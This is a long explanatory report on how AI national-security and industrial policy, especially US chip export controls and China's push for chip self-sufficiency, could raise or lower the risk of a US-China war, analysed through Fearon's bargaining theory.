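# National security and industrial policy for AI, and the risk of great-power war

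## How AI policy could lead to war or help prevent it

Governments now treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of national security. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, China subsidizes its own firms to make substitutes, and smaller states bargain for access to computing power. Officials usually defend these measures as protection against depending on a rival or being defeated by one. The measures may also affect the chance of a war between great powers, above all between the United States and China. Judging whether they do requires a theory of why states fight.

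### What governments are competing for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, though definitions vary slightly. The essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, mostly require human-level performance on a general range of valuable tasks, with some autonomy. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. Since 29 September 2026 the American government has also used "Super Intelligence" as its official name for AI in general, a much looser sense of the word.

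Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI. Industrial policy is government action to build up chosen industries through subsidies, purchases, ownership, protection or planning. A middle power is a state, such as France or Japan, that has significant diplomatic or industrial influence but cannot match the United States or China in frontier AI.

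Governments link AI to national power for four main reasons. Machines that do most human work could speed up economic growth. In cyber operations, a system that finds software flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. Some analysts expect AI to help design biological weapons, or to find the submarines and mobile missile launchers that nuclear deterrence depends on. Finally, AI can speed up AI research. If each generation of systems helps build a better one, progress may keep accelerating, which researchers call an intelligence explosion, and a small lead could become a very large one. Rendall and colleagues think the coding agents that AI engineers already use are arguably an early stage of this. They also report the sceptics' reply that procurement and production slow down even brilliant ideas.

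How much a lead in AI is worth depends on what kind of technology AI turns out to be. *Converging Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) sorts opinion into three camps, which see AI as an overhyped "mirage", a powerful but "normal" technology comparable to steam or electricity, or a path to "autonomous power" in systems that may escape human control. A head start of a few months might seem worth a war to a government in the third camp, but hardly to anyone in the first two.

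### Who makes an AI chip

No country makes an advanced AI chip alone. The work runs roughly as follows.

1. American firms, Nvidia foremost among them, design the chip. They own no factories for making it.
2. They send the design to Taiwan, where Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) builds the circuits on wafers of silicon. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.
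3. TSMC depends on foreign tools. The Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns, and Japanese firms supply much of the equipment and many of the chemicals for the steps around the printing.
4. South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-speed memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data.
5. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals that go into the magnets and precision motors of chipmaking tools, among many other products.

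At nearly every step in the AI supply chain, a few firms, sometimes only one, can hold up everyone else, and so can the governments that regulate them. This gives those governments leverage that their rivals have reason to escape.

### Why states fight when a bargain would be cheaper

War destroys things that both sides value, so Fearon (1995) asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why two rational governments would fight instead of agreeing beforehand to the settlement they expect from the fighting.

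His example is a division of $100 between two parties. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each. Any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than a war. More generally, let p be state A's chance of winning, and let c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> be the two sides' costs of war, measured as shares of the stake. Both sides prefer peace whenever A receives a share between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>. The costs of war create this bargaining range, and higher costs widen it. The result requires that leaders do not enjoy risk for its own sake and that they can divide the stake.

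Explaining a war therefore requires showing why the two sides failed to reach a deal, not just what a state could gain by fighting. Fearon found essentially two explanations for this failure that work for rational states.

One is private information. If each party in the example feels certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 satisfies both. Rational governments can hold conflicting estimates when each knows things the other doesn't, and talking does not solve the problem because each gains by exaggerating its strength or resolve. In 1904 Russian leaders believed that they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it told them so, and revealing its war plan would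 have undermined the plan.

The other is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some deal to war but no authority can hold them to it. One version arises when striking first gives a large advantage. Suppose, keeping Fearon's $100 prize and $20 cost of war to each side, that attacking first raises a side's chance of winning from 50 to 65 per cent. A surprise attack is then worth $45, so neither side wants to break a split that gives each between $45 and $55. At 75 per cent, a surprise attack is worth $55 to each side, and no split of the $100 is stable.

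Shifts in power can also lead to war. A rising state might avoid an attack today by promising not to exploit its future strength, but the promise is hard to believe because the state will have reason to demand more once it is stronger. Fearon stresses that the declining state need not fear a later invasion to consider attacking now. It may fear only the terms it would have to accept in peacetime. In 1914, German leaders expected Russia to press harder in the Balkans as its military power grew, and no Russian promise of restraint would have been enforceable. This fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, though Fearon does not claim that it caused the war by itself.

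A commitment problem can also arise when states bargain over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. AI chips are somewhat similar, since a government that concedes compute may face a stronger rival later. But they fit Fearon's version of the problem only loosely, because it requires that even the smallest possible concession shift the military odds abruptly, and governments can concede chips a thousand at a time.

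Sole control of a superintelligence is a stake that cannot be divided. Fearon allowed that such stakes could cause war in principle but doubted that many real disputes involve them. Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisible stakes are really commitment problems. Fearon's model also leaves out leaders who reason badly and leaders who leave others to suffer the losses of war. He thought both important, and nothing about AI makes either less likely.

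### Five routes to war

An *expected power shift* can prompt a preventive attack, made now because the attacker expects to be weaker relative to its rival later. Suppose China's leaders learn that an American laboratory's systems have begun to design their own successors, and conclude that the United States will soon hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on every rival. They would have little reason to trust American assurances, for the reason just given, and bombing the data centres might look better than waiting. In Fearon's model, the choice depends on how steep the expected decline is relative to the losses from war. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a state would attack: policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not work, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Yet they think a government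 might accept the risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two mechanisms and finds a significant risk of war before any state reaches superintelligence, mainly from the commitment problem.

The second route is an *arms race* driven by a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A Chinese planner could reasonably see a threat in what the commission's members might call prudence, and propose the same for China. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence,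 but think it may feel compelled to if American talk of a race takes hold. Fearon objected that the security dilemma alone does not explain why two frightened states fail to strike a deal. An arms race is best understood as an indirect route to war, because it produces secrecy and sudden changes in relative power that can wreck a bargain.

Automation can speed up crises. If two navies in a narrow strait each have drones that are allowed to return fire without waiting for an officer, one misread signal could start an exchange that neither government chose, and both sides could have losses to avenge before ministers meet. The Center for Strategic and International Studies paper *Algorithmic Stability* notes that several accounts warn of such "flash wars", but criticizes the literature for neglecting the bargaining advantages AI might bring. If speed also favors whoever shoots first, it narrows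 the range of peaceful settlements that both sides would accept. Opinion is divided on the extreme case, automated nuclear launch. Rendall and colleagues point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent and worry that a weaker state losing ground might want something similar. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* rejects the idea that AI will start a nuclear war any time soon.

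*Broken trade ties* can lower the costs of war in Fearon's model and so narrow the bargaining range, because fighting interrupts little commerce between economies that have already separated. Dale Copeland's book *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) instead emphasises what leaders expect. *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (Snyder 2015) summarises his theory as saying that interdependence can promote peace or war, depending on how states expect future trade to go and whether they think dependence will benefit them or leave them vulnerable. A state has reason to stay at peace if it expects to keep its suppliers, but may fight while it still can if it expects to lose them. For example, the United States, Japan's main source of oil, cut off supplies in the summer of 1941, which made war more urgent for Japan, and Japan attacked in December. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro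 and Debs 2018) objects that such studies do not trace expectations to objective features of the international system. Expectations are also hard to judge in practice, since an export ban is public but outsiders can only guess how long Chinese leaders expect it to last.

The last route is *misjudged capability*. Governments cannot count AI the way they count missiles, and Rendall and colleagues add that existing tests of it are imprecise and often wrong. A state might enter a confrontation confident of winning, unaware that its rival had penetrated its command networks, while the rival was equally confident because of that access. The rival would then hold private information, as in the 1904 case. Two military staffs could also study the same evidence about a new technology and honestly disagree. Fearon's strict model excludes this, though he conceded that such limits on reasoning may cause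 more disagreements about relative strength than secrets do. Karl Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, so fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if no such strike were possible.

### Four routes to peace

A *deterrent lead* is so clear that the rival sees nothing to gain from fighting. If better AI let American forces defend Taiwan with near certainty, and Chinese commanders knew it, Beijing would be less tempted to invade. But while a lead is still growing, the rival expects power to shift against it, and its best moment to attack is before that shift is complete. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States in 2024 to build a healthy lead, part of which it could later use to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that he seems to assume China would not launch a preventive war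 in the meantime.

*Mutual dependence* raises the cost of war. American manufacturers buy Chinese rare earths and Chinese AI firms want American-designed chips, so a war would hurt both. In Fearon's example, raising the cost of war from $20 to $30 widens the range of acceptable splits from between $30 and $70 to between $20 and $80. But Monteiro and Debs note that a state may press its demands harder if it knows that trade has made war costlier for its enemy, so dependence could make war more or less likely overall. Dependence also reassures a government only if it expects the supplies to continue, as Copeland argues.

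*Transparency* directly addresses the problem of states misjudging each other's capabilities. Two governments might, for example, let inspectors see how much compute each has in its largest data centres. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI when nobody knows what a rival has, and suggests that a faster, more open race might be safer than a slow one. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, sees speed as the danger, because competitors under pressure cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's case depends on whether openness would survive that pressure, which the editors do not settle. Transparency can also weaken the state that offers it. Japan could not have shown Russia its strength in 1904 without losing some of it, and a state that opens its data centres to inspectors may also show an enemy what to attack.

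Finally, rivals can accept *agreed limits*. A simple one is a mutual promise that only humans will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. In Fearon's model, even a rising state has a motive to limit its own strength, since doing so may spare it an attack. But a limit helps with a commitment problem only if each side can detect cheating in time to respond. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues, doubt that traditional arms control can provide such detection for AI, because civilian and military systems are often functionally identical and inspectors would have to look into a state's economic and military secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce visible differences between civilian and military systems, such as separate hardware for the military ones. Rendall and colleagues mention a more hopeful possibility, that AGI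 might help monitor agreements and make states' promises binding.

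## American controls on chip exports to China

The United States and China have agreed on almost no limits to AI, but since October 2022 the American government has controlled sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. An export control is a legal rule that forbids selling a good, tool or service abroad, or requires a licence to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes the rules on chips and has revised them almost every year, sometimes to loosen them.

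### From the 2022 rule to the H200 licences

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rule on 7 October 2022 and later described its aim as restricting China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". The rule covered chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips, because developers train large models on thousands of chips working together. In response, Nvidia designed versions with slower connections for its Chinese customers.

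A year later, on 17 October 2023, BIS closed that gap by replacing its test of connection speed with one of performance density, which is processing power relative to the area of the chip. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the new rules also covered more chipmaking equipment and extended licensing to 43 countries to keep Chinese buyers from routing orders through a third country. In December 2024 BIS added controls on the high-speed memory that AI chips use. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs read the December rules as an effort to delay China's advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry, a much broader aim than keeping processors from the Chinese military.

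The Biden administration's last rule, the "AI diffusion" rule of 13 January 2025, covered the whole world and sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, while arms-embargoed states such as China and Russia could buy none. Dozens of other countries, including India, Israel and Poland, faced national caps on computing power. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the rule to Allied rationing in the First World War. One reason for the rule was that Chinese companies were using American chips without importing them. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast recorded that month, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He added that Malaysia had been building about three gigawatts of data centres, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at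 the start of 2024, and that much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that BIS mainly issued warnings for the time being. For example, BIS now considered supplying chips to a data centre that trained models for Chinese companies a "red flag" for possible military use, but did not forbid it outright.

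Policy on individual chips was even less steady. Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall just under the 2023 thresholds. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped the sales. In July the administration promised to grant the licences, and in August President Trump said Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales.

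In December 2025 the administration went further and agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much stronger chip. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now classes as Chinese military companies. Nvidia and AMD had not delivered any of these chips by that date, and Nvidia says it has since stopped supplying H200s to China.

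### How a control works

Whether a chip needs a licence depends first on its total processing performance, or TPP. This is roughly the number of operations the chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The H200 has the same processing power and more memory. The 2023 rules put any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more under the strictest control. They applied lower thresholds to chips with high performance density, to prevent buyers from assembling the same power from many small chips. The H20's TPP was about 2,370, just below a threshold of 2,400, and its performance density was too low to meet the other tests.

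The United States claims authority over these chips even though Taiwanese factories make most of them. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can regulate goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, and almost every advanced chip factory uses at least one of these. A server assembled by a Taiwanese firm and sold to a Malaysian one can therefore require an American licence.

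Whether a chip export needs a licence depends on the buyer as well as the chip. BIS required licences for exports to about 40 countries before November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and also for exports to any company headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another arms-embargoed country. The headquarters test exists because a Chinese company can easily set up a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS also keeps the Entity List, a blacklist of companies that need a licence to receive anything covered by American export rules, usually with a presumption of refusal.

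For other buyers, BIS may review applications case by case. The outcome then depends more on officials' judgment than on the chip's performance threshold. The administration used this kind of review to open the way for H200 exports, although the chip was as powerful as before.

Enforcement depends heavily on exporters, which must identify their customers and refuse a sale if they know of, or have good reason to suspect, a forbidden use. Resale is the weak point, because an honest exporter may never learn where its chips went. Nvidia, for example, sells mostly to companies that build servers, which sell to cloud companies, which may sell or rent to others.

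### Renting chips instead of buying them

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer that could not buy an H100 could often rent access to one. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

BIS announced a new rule on 16 November (its press release is dated 15 November) and put it into effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual admission that other parts of the government had taken over its work.

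The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that the supplier knows provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or the other arms-embargoed countries. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Suppose a data centre in Norway wants 5,000 H200s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company. Those 1,000 chips amount to about 15.8 million TPP, so the supplier needs a licence. If the centre rents out only 700, it stays below the threshold. It cannot avoid the rule by splitting the 1,000 chips between two sites that share workloads, because BIS counts linked data centres together. It also cannot order the chips for a Norwegian bank and lease them to the Chinese company a year later,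 because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also covers a non-Chinese customer that uses the chips to train models for a Chinese one. If the Norwegian operator will not describe how it checks its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use.

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to any user in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt, but their suppliers must send BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight list a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, which is related to the Gulf deals.

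The only exemption for Chinese use covers "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for online shops and social media. If the supplier reports the arrangement, a company like ByteDance could keep renting chips abroad to choose videos for its users, but it could not train a chatbot on the same terms. Under the American exemption, an American company's data centre in Malaysia can import chips without a licence, but it still needs one to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

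BIS will consider licence applications case by case, so the controls are not quite a ban. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The new rule formally repeals the abandoned diffusion rule, but its threshold is stricter. WilmerHale notes that the diffusion rule would have let a company export more than twice as much computing power without a licence, as a low-volume order.

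It is uncertain whether BIS has the authority to control remote access to chips. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote computing, and WilmerHale infers from this that BIS thought it needed a change in the law. Congress has not passed the bill. BIS also claims that an older rule already required a licence if a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre's chips, and it advises firms that broke this rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about past deals "contestable", which seems fair given what BIS used to tell cloud companies.

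### Nvidia and Megaspeed

The rule appeared during a scandal over Megaspeed, one of these cloud companies. American authorities have investigated since 2024 whether Megaspeed, which is based in Singapore and was a major Nvidia customer, diverted restricted chips to China.

Commerce investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list the next month, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments reported in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. On 8 November 2026, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. He resigned four days later, but Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed it to. The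 same day, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List.

The more serious claims remain allegations. The *New York Times* reported on 29 October that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. Beijing calls the accusation "groundless", according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Megaspeed says it obeys American export controls and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. BIS justified the listing by citing a "significant risk" of diversion, but the rule does not assert that any diversion took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes. Politicians have been less careful. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, opened its 3 December hearing by saying that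 "our national security was jeopardized", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

At that hearing Huang said he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*), and in his opening statement he denied that it had knowingly sold to anyone who diverted chips. Senators reminded him that in November 2025, five months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, he had told Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion" to China. Huang answered that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed diverted chips, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. House members who had questioned Nvidia's general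 counsel in private the day before said that the counsel had contradicted Huang, but only their account of that session is public.

The Megaspeed case is most informative about enforcement. BIS blacklisted the company seventeen months after Nvidia had decided to stop selling to it. The *Times* reported that Commerce agents had worked on the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department followed proper procedure. Before the Megaspeed listing, BIS had added no company to the Entity List since October 2025. The scope of the listing is disputed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told reporters that it lacks the usual footnote extending a ban to foreign-made goods that contain American technology. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports BIS's reply that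 sending Megaspeed any advanced AI chip is now unlawful, wherever the chip comes from.

### Three bills in the defence package

BIS can loosen export controls as easily as it can tighten them, and many members of Congress no longer trust it to decide which to do. On 3 December Scott agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. People familiar with the matter told the journalist Maggie Eastland that he was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed.

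The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling China chips as powerful as Blackwell, the generation after the H200. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months, but Lau and colleagues, writing two days before Scott's decision, describe the ban in the revised text as permanent. The Act would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, explains that it would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules, which could make it harder for a future administration to relax them. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not have Blackwell chips, so the Act's immediate effect might be small. By Eastland's account, H200 sales would still be subject to licensing.

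The Chip Security Act, a response to smuggling, directs the Commerce Department to require some way of tracking the location of advanced AI chips sent abroad or monitoring the inventory. Chipmakers would have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached a prohibited user. An industry group that includes Nvidia had objected that tracking was untested and perhaps technically infeasible. That objection became harder to make on 30 November, when Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to run Nvidia software that locates chips.

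The MATCH Act would have American officials negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan over sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and then direct the administration to impose American controls on foreign companies' sales as well. An earlier version would have barred firms such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, while the current one would require these firms to ask for American permission. ASML expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China, so the Dutch government has much to lose in the negotiations.

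None of the three is law. Before mid-October, the House passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate's armed services committee approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). By 4 December, negotiators had not published the combined text, though Eastland's sources expected it within days, and neither chamber had voted on it. Eastland does not list the separate Remote Access Security Act among the bills in the package. But if the AI Overwatch Act keeps its remote-access provisions, Congress may still supply some of the authority that BIS's November rule arguably lacks.

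This year's bills are likely to pass, but not certain to. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to drop the Gain AI Act, which would have let American buyers claim chips before any went to China. The administration usually lobbies during the talks that merge the House and Senate versions, and this year's bills have come through most of those talks with few changes.

### What the controls have achieved

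Smuggling is hard to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a central estimate of about 140,000. That range is too wide to show how well the controls work. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, more than six times the central estimate. Had those chips been delivered, licensed sales would have added far more to China's supply than smuggling. The same administration now requires a foreign data centre to obtain a licence before renting about 750 such chips to Chinese customers.

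Few approved chips seem to have reached China. Officials call H200 exports minimal, and Nvidia tells investors to expect no revenue from the country. It earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October, but in August it described its revenue from Chinese data centres as near zero. American licensing only partly explains this, because Beijing has also discouraged purchases.

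Chinese companies have relied on rented chips instead. The amount is uncertain but appears to be large. Nvidia said in July that restricting such rentals could have "a material impact on our business". When the Huang scandal broke, Chinese AI companies tried to rent more Nvidia computing power abroad before Washington could act, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt* (2026). The controls up to November therefore let Chinese developers use many of the chips they were not allowed to own.

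The controls' effect on AI is harder to establish. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index of model ability. At the start of 2026 it found that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap of between four and fourteen months. Such an index can hide large differences between abilities. The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 comparison covered only cyber tasks, so it does not measure the overall gap between the two countries.

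A seven-month gap does not show whether the controls have worked. Without them, American companies might still be ahead, since they have more money and started earlier, or China might have drawn level. The gap is also weak evidence of how Chinese companies would fare without any American chips, because they trained some of their models on ones that they stockpiled, smuggled or rented. The November rule may provide a better test. If it survives and BIS enforces it, the gap should widen over the next year or two, unless Chinese chips improve quickly enough to make up the loss.

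### A stabilising lead or containment

*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, carries a statement by its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, who claims that the November rule "will help protect America's lead in the AI race". This becomes an argument about peace only if one also assumes that China is less likely to fight if it expects to lose. If China is catching up, the controls might also help by making the shift in power more gradual, which would give American leaders less reason to consider force while they are still ahead.

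If Chinese leaders think they are falling behind, however, controls that enlarge the American lead make that decline steeper, and in Fearon's model a declining state has a reason to act early. Whether the controls discourage a war or provoke one depends on how the gap changes. On Epoch's figures, it has gone up and down without growing very large. A lead of seven months is probably too small either to persuade Chinese commanders that a war over Taiwan is hopeless or to frighten them into starting one. That would change in an intelligence explosion, because the side with more compute could then pull away within months. Supporters of the controls would say that this is exactly when the United States needs the lead, but it is also when China would have the most reason to strike.

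Critics also say that the controls signal containment, an intention to hold back China's whole economy and not just its armed forces. Defenders can reply that a government bent on containment would not leave some chips legal, license H200s or exempt recommender systems. The exemption is narrow, however, and covers nothing that generates text, images or code. American officials do not always keep to the military justification either. The December 2024 rules seem to have aimed at China's chip industry as a whole, and Moolenaar calls China "our foremost enemy" in his statement. Chinese planners would therefore be unwise to assume that the controls are aimed only at the armed forces.

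Huang and some Trump officials have argued that Chinese developers will stay dependent on American technology if they can buy from Nvidia, and that otherwise they will buy from Huawei, whose chips improve with every order. Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing set a goal of self-sufficiency in chips years before 2022 and would have pursued it regardless. They add that Huawei cannot replace Nvidia, however much money it has, while Chinese factories lack the best chipmaking machines. This reply is strong only as long as the controls on those machines hold, which is why the MATCH Act matters to people whose main concern is Nvidia. Even if Beijing would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway, the controls could still have made it more urgent, as critics argue.

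The argument that trade discourages war is weak for chips. Nvidia's sales to Chinese data centres had almost vanished before the new bills advanced, so a ban on Blackwell would interrupt very little commerce that might restrain a war. ASML's sales provide a stronger reason to avoid war because they account for a fifth of a large company's revenue. Renting out compute also gives Washington influence, without handing over any hardware, because a Chinese company that trains its models on American chips in Malaysia depends on the United States every day and can lose access at once. The November rule gives up some of that influence by restricting rentals in order to slow Chinese developers down.

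Copeland's theory, though, depends on how much trade states expect in future, and American policy has given China little reason to expect steady trade. Washington allowed sales of the H20, stopped them, and allowed them again within about three months. It approved sales of hundreds of thousands of H200s, but within a year Nvidia had stopped shipping them. No sensible Chinese buyer would depend on the next licence, so the reversals probably encouraged Chinese companies to find substitutes and earned little of the goodwill that steady sales might have brought. A fixed ban would at least let those companies plan, but it would also end any hope in Beijing of continued supply.

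The AI Overwatch Act would provide some of that certainty. A president who needed Congress's approval to relax the controls could refuse China chips more credibly, but would also be less able to promise them, which even a supporter of the controls might regret. If the United States ever wanted China to accept limits on military AI or inspections of its data centres, access to chips would be one of the few things it could offer.

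## China's push for self-sufficiency and its rare-earth controls

Each new American control strengthens the case within China for self-sufficiency in chips. In 2025 Chinese leaders learned how badly American factories need Chinese metals. Beijing now pays for substitutes for Nvidia's chips and uses export licences on rare earths to discourage Washington from adding restrictions.

### Spreading AI or reaching AGI first

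In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan (then about $150 billion). The 2030 date was not a deadline for AGI, though outsiders sometimes quote it as one.

The "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025 is a better guide to current policy. The State Council told ministries and provinces to use AI in science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. It wants AI devices and agents to reach 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. These targets are hard to measure, and the initiative set none for AGI. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan repeated the AI Plus programme and called for "extraordinary measures" to master chips and other technologies that foreigners control. The legislature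 approved the plan in March 2026.

China can spread AI through its economy without the newest models. A factory, for example, can inspect welds with a year-old one. To reach AGI first, Beijing would probably have to concentrate its best chips and engineers in a few laboratories to train ever larger models, leaving fewer chips for everyone else.

Much of the evidence supports Rendall and colleagues' doubt that China is racing. When the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, held a study session on AI in April 2025, Xi Jinping stressed self-reliance and practical applications. Alibaba, one of the largest spenders, promised in February 2025 to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in AI and cloud computing over three years, less than Meta invested in 2025 alone. The developer DeepSeek plans a data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 Huawei chips, but it wants them to run its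 models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese technology at Georgetown University, argue that China is pursuing AGI. They point to state-backed institutes that work openly towards it, often by routes other than large language models, such as robots that learn from the physical world. In a 2025 study of Wuhan, they argued that the city's effort to embed AI in industry and public life is itself a path to AGI, because the systems would learn wherever they were used. The Politburo's call in April 2023 for attention to developing general AI also supports their view. The founders of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say that AGI is their goal.

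The case that China is racing to build a general intelligence is weaker than the case that it is not. An institute with a state grant is far from a national programme, and it is doubtful that data from Wuhan's factories would produce a general intelligence. But low spending is poor evidence of low ambition when American controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, because a government that wanted to race but lacked the chips would act much like one that did not want to. If Chinese factories began to produce enough chips, Beijing could choose whether to race, and its decision would be better evidence of its intentions than its current plans are.

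### Paying for Chinese chips

The central government's main instrument is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, which buys shares in chip companies. It raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, roughly $95 billion in all. TSMC invested about $41 billion in 2025 alone, more than 40% of that total. A separate fund for AI companies started in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan.

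Support for individual companies is harder to total because it also comes from cities, state banks and tax offices. In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group with a stake in the issue, estimated state support for Huawei's move into chipmaking at about $30 billion. The Big Fund also owns part of Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), which makes Huawei's chips.

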